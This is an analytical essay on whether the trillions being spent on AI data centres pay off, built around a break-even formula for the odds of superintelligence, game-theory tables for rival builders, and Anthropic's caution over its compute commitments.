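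Brooks finds that companies are borrowing far less, relative to their savings, than in the technology bubble of the early 2000s. Wang and Chen note that households haven't borrowed heavily to invest, unlike before the 2008 crisis. They worry more about pension savers, whose index funds now depend on a few AI companies, and about suppliers that would all lose orders at once. They want regulators to watch how much of the sector's money is borrowed and how closely the companies depend on one another.

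Debt prices are in one way better evidence than share prices, because they depend on whether AI short of superintelligence can earn enough to repay the loans. A shareholder with a 5% chance of a 21-fold payout from superintelligence can accept a likely loss, but a lender gets back the loan and interest at best. Superintelligence could even hurt lenders if it designed chips that made the ones securing their loans worthless.

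MSCI reports that since late 2025 the extra interest many hyperscalers pay compared with the government has risen gradually towards the level normal for large, safe companies. This is a mild warning, mostly about companies with other profits to fall back on. The rates private funds charge on loans for single data centres would be better evidence, but those loans seldom trade publicly.

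## Spending as a bet on superintelligence: probability, timing and rivalry

Some shareholders may accept a likely loss for a small chance of superintelligence. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), David Cahn argued that the newest AI spending made sense only as a bet of this kind, because "nothing short of AGI" could justify companies' plans for 100 or even 250 GW of new data centres. At Goldman's figure of $42 billion per gigawatt, those data centres would cost $4.2–10.5 trillion, while ChatGPT was bringing in a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic about $5 billion.

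Cahn distinguished between the probability of AGI that investors' spending implied and the probability that scientists would give from the evidence. Spending was rising while scientists were pushing back their forecasts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had declared that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, was dead. Another co-founder, Andrej Karpathy, expected "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn wrote that by December 2025 the consensus put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, and he warned that today's data centres might be outdated by then. He mainly criticised Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were concentrating on selling existing AI.

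Both parts of the argument look weaker now. In his July 2026 update, Cahn conceded that AI coding had opened a clearer path to earning money from data centres than when he began his calculations in 2023. He was impressed that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown from nothing to a rumoured $60 billion. But his estimate of the revenue required had nearly doubled in a year, so the update doesn't show that AI without AGI can pay for all the infrastructure.

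Forecast timelines for advanced AI have also shortened again. METR, the nonprofit that ran the programmer trials, spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that extending this trend implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and calls the extrapolation naive. Even so, the date it implies is earlier than most outside researchers had projected.

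Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The break-even probability

Cahn never put a number on the probability that the spending implies, but a short formula can. Suppose companies invest I today, and their data centres will earn income with a present value of R even without superintelligence. With probability p, superintelligence arrives after T years and adds V to the value of the world economy. The investors keep a share s of that, which is worth sV ÷ (1 + r)^T today at a discount rate of r. They break even when

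I = R + p × sV ÷ (1 + r)^T

Solving for p gives

p = (I − R)(1 + r)^T / (sV)

For illustration, take the $1.73 trillion that Goldman expects six companies to spend in 2026 and 2027 as I. Let R be $1.2 trillion, T five years, r 10% and V $100 trillion. If investors keep 5% of the value, then

p = ($1.73tn − $1.2tn) × 1.1⁵ ÷ (0.05 × $100tn) = $0.85tn ÷ $5tn ≈ 17%

If they keep 20%, p is only about 4%.

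None of these inputs is a forecast. R would be about $1.2 trillion if the data centres took in roughly $360 billion a year for five years, three quarters of Goldman's threshold. At a 10% discount rate, a V of $100 trillion is equivalent to a permanent gain of $10 trillion a year, or about 9% of world output. Some growth models in which AI does most human work predict much larger gains, and others much smaller ones.

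| Change to the inputs | Break-even p if investors keep 5% | If they keep 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4% |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2 years | 13% | 3% |
| Superintelligence arrives in 10 years | 27% | 7% |
| Discount rate of 15% | 27% | 7% |
| R is $0.8tn | 30% | 7% |
| V is $20tn | 85% | 21% |
| V is $500tn | 3% | 1% |
| Spending continues until 2030 | 48% | 12% |

If the data centres met Goldman's threshold in full, their ordinary income would repay the $1.73 trillion at a 10% discount rate, and the break-even probability of superintelligence would be zero. So a small improvement in ordinary AI revenue can matter as much to an investor as a large change in the odds of superintelligence. The higher discount rate also lowers the present value of the ordinary income, from $1.2 trillion to $1.06 trillion.

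The share of the gains that investors capture matters as much as the probability of superintelligence and is even harder to estimate. If investors kept only the 2.2% that Nordhaus found for past innovations, the break-even probability would be 39%. Two people who agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in five years can therefore disagree about whether the spending is justified, if one expects a single lab to control it and the other expects a price war.

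The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for investors because it includes the spending that continues while the companies wait for superintelligence. Goldman expects them to spend another $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030, which the returns from the same superintelligence would also have to cover. The row assumes that this later spending falls short by the same 31% as the earlier spending, and that the companies pay it all three years from now. A slow arrival costs more than discounting alone would imply, because every extra year brings another round of data centres.

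The formula also assumes that investors care only about the average outcome. Suppose six equal firms compete and one takes the whole prize. Compared with an equal split, each firm has a sixth of the chance of winning six times as much, so the break-even probability is unchanged, but five of the six firms lose money even if superintelligence arrives.

### What is left when superintelligence arrives

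Most of the chips that companies are buying now will be worn out or outdated in five years. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that after the next generation of chips shipped, "You couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the H100's generation. Huang was promoting the newer chips, and H100s still earn rent. But buying chips today is a poor way to secure computing power for when superintelligence arrives. Cahn thinks depreciation makes any argument for stockpiling computing power "tenuous at best".

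If the price of computing keeps falling at the rate in Epoch AI's model, a dollar will buy 3.4 times as much in five years. A company that waited until then, earning 10% a year on its money, could buy about 5.5 times as much computing as it can now. But it would give up whatever it would have earned from customers in the meantime, plus any lasting advantage of having started early.

The present hardware also couldn't produce a $10 trillion yearly gain by itself unless a superintelligence needed far less computing than Epoch AI assumes. At Epoch AI's very uncertain starting price of $1 million per digital worker, $1.21 trillion of hardware would run about 1.2 million workers, and each would have to add more than $8 million a year. If that price is roughly right, most of the gain would come from data centres that nobody has paid for yet, and their owners would want a share.

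If superintelligence instead arrived in two years, today's chips would have about three years of life left and could be used to run it. Demand for computing would exceed supply, so the owners of those chips could charge very high rents until chip production caught up.

Buildings last longer. If they could be sold after five years for their remaining book value of about $345 billion, this would add $214 billion to R in today's money and cut the break-even probability from 17% to 10%. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an earlier essay by Cahn, gives a reason to doubt they would sell for that much. Cooling systems and the power each rack of chips draws keep changing, so a data centre designed for one generation of chips may suit the next one badly. The essay also mentions industry experts who think nobody will train a leading model twice in the same data centre.

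Land with a power connection may keep its value better than the chips or the building. A data centre takes about two years to build, and Cahn expected shortages of generators, cooling units and skilled workers to delay many of them in 2026. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, a company with a powered site could install new chips while its rivals waited for equipment. Two years is a long lead compared with the few months by which open models trail closed ones.

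Expertise and customers also carry over, but a lab can lose them more easily. Engineers who learned to run very large clusters can take that knowledge to a competitor. Customers tend to stay with one lab, though a rival with the only superintelligence would presumably win them over quickly.

The formula should count only the extra share a company gains by spending early. Suppose a company would keep 20% of the value of superintelligence if it spent early and 15% if it waited. Spending early then adds five percentage points, so the break-even probability is 17%, not 4%.

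### Whether spending brings superintelligence closer

The formula also treats p as fixed, although companies hope that their spending will raise it. How much spending raises p depends on whether AI improves through more computing or better methods.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI's abilities. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a lab could in future stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

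That is a tiny amount of computing compared with the build-out. At 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar of H100 chips, 10²⁶ operations take $100 million of chips running at full speed for a year. The hardware in Goldman's sum could do that more than 12,000 times a year. But the largest runs may be well above the limit. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so its biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

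At OpenAI, too, spending more on pretraining didn't produce the better model. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text after pretraining than the model behind o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of AI abilities and o3 scored 149, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

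Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs need it to test new ideas, run reinforcement learning and generate artificial training data. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

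Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that combines the two inputs to research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling computing alone speeds up progress by 37%, doubling labour alone speeds it up by 46%, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. METR credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a lab would also buy more computing for its researchers if they became more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. Cotra's calculation, which gives computing and labour equal weight, implies that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast with AI, close to the 12 times that staff informally report.

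This formula gives a reason to spend on computing besides larger training runs. AI systems that do research run on chips, so if AI did all the research, a lab could get both of the formula's inputs by buying computing, and doubling its computing would double its progress. The Information reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending.

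Some algorithms also work well only with a lot of computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a large one. If many improvements were like this, a lab short of chips couldn't find or use them. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how labs seem to measure progress, but the labs haven't published the data needed to settle it.

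Cahn suspected in 2025 that the race might even delay AGI. High salaries were drawing researchers out of universities, and companies wanted results within one to three years, which left little room for unfashionable ideas. The past year's progress is evidence against this, but the concern would matter again if present methods stalled, because fewer people would be working on alternatives.

If Kaplan is right, better methods raise p, the chance of superintelligence, but lower s by weakening the connection between owning the most data centres and owning the best AI. A company with more chips could still serve more customers and run more experiments, but it couldn't rely on the cost of a training run to keep rivals out.

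Labs may also slow themselves down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs stop at "common limits" until they can understand and monitor their models better. Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. At a 10% discount rate, a six-week delay raises the break-even probability only from 17.1% to 17.3%. A two-year pause would raise it to 21%, and the chips would also be two years older.

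### Why rivals keep building

A company may build even if it thinks the industry is spending too much. Sequoia Capital argues in an essay that if you were certain AI would transform the economy and you owned the only AI company, you would take your time, wait for revenue and put power plants in the right places. A company with rivals can't wait, because if it doesn't buy the land, power and equipment now, another will.

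Suppose two firms share customers who will bring in $100 billion of profit before the cost of new data centres. Each firm can either build a data centre for $30 billion or hold back. If both do the same thing, they split the customers. If only one builds, it wins $90 billion of that profit because the other can't keep up.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A earns $50bn, B earns $50bn | A earns $10bn, B earns $60bn |
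| Firm A builds | A earns $60bn, B earns $10bn | A earns $20bn, B earns $20bn |

Firms A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $10 billion more by building, whatever the other does, so both build. Each ends up with $20 billion, when it could have had $50 billion if neither had built. Neither firm has made a mistake or been too optimistic about AI.

Each firm builds as long as the data centre costs less than the $40 billion of business it protects. Hopes for superintelligence raise that limit. If there is a 10% chance that the customers will be worth $1 trillion rather than $100 billion, their expected value is $190 billion, and the business at stake rises to $76 billion. Both firms would then build even if a data centre cost $70 billion, and each would expect a profit of $25 billion, compared with $95 billion if neither built. So a more valuable market can lead to much more spending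 but hardly any more profit.

Executives have described their spending in similar terms. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as Dubach reports. In September 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that an AI bubble was "definitely" possible, but Meta still spent $72 billion on capex that year. Executives might say the same things to defend spending they had worse reasons for, so these statements are weak evidence that the spending makes financial sense for each company.

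Sequoia Capital adds a defensive motive for the spending. Only companies that can survive large write-offs can now compete in AI infrastructure, so overbuilding may protect the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Google from smaller challengers. Startups and other customers benefit because they can rent computing power that others overpaid for.

The two-firm example leaves out growth in demand. If customers want more computing than both firms can supply, a firm can fill a new data centre without taking business from its rival. That is closer to the market of late 2026. The example will fit better once enough data centres have opened to meet demand at today's prices, but the companies will have spent the money by then.

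A race is also more dangerous when everyone in it relies on the same forecast. Dubach notes that telecom companies in the 1990s justified their networks with a claim from WorldCom, which was selling capacity, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. It actually doubled about once a year.

If every lab kept to them, shared limits on AI development would bring some firms closer to the table cell where both hold back. Labs propose these limits for safety. But a limit on pretraining wouldn't stop anyone from building data centres to serve customers, and Kaplan warns that labs would respond to a pretraining cap by doing more reinforcement learning, which also uses computing power.

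### How much a lab dares to buy

AI labs have the most to gain from superintelligence, but they can't bet as freely as hyperscalers. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one to two years. The company wasn't buying far more computing because he was much less sure how soon that AI would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Amodei thought the delay could be one or two years, and could imagine five. A new drug, for instance, still needs trials, factories and approval after AI has designed it.

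Amodei worries about ordering more computing than Anthropic's revenue can pay for. That revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in two years, roughly the time it takes to build and reserve a data centre. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would take in $250 billion and owe $1 trillion. Amodei said that even with $800 billion of revenue, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

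The break-even formula assumes that the investor is still in business when superintelligence arrives. A lab that signs take-or-pay contracts for 2027 can go bankrupt if superintelligence arrives one year later than the lab expected. Amazon could absorb the same delay. A hyperscaler can therefore rationally bet more than a lab that gives superintelligence the same odds.

Caution has also been expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the company had to make up its shortage of computing at short-term prices. That cost it some profit, but buying too much computing could have ruined it.

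Anthropic has committed to far more spending since February, but its yearly commitments through 2030 average about 1.4 times its October run rate. That is a much smaller bet than ordering a hundred times current revenue, as in Amodei's example. Against those commitments, Kahn reports, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed future sales in June. It has also been offering discounts to businesses that accept fixed minimum payments over several years.

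Anthropic can also get out of some of its commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that only $4.3 billion of the company's $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments is due by September 2027. The SpaceX contract is one of two with a 90-day exit, together worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. These exits pass part of the risk to the data-centre owners, who have to decide what to build about two years before it opens. On 19 November Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing Anthropic would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).
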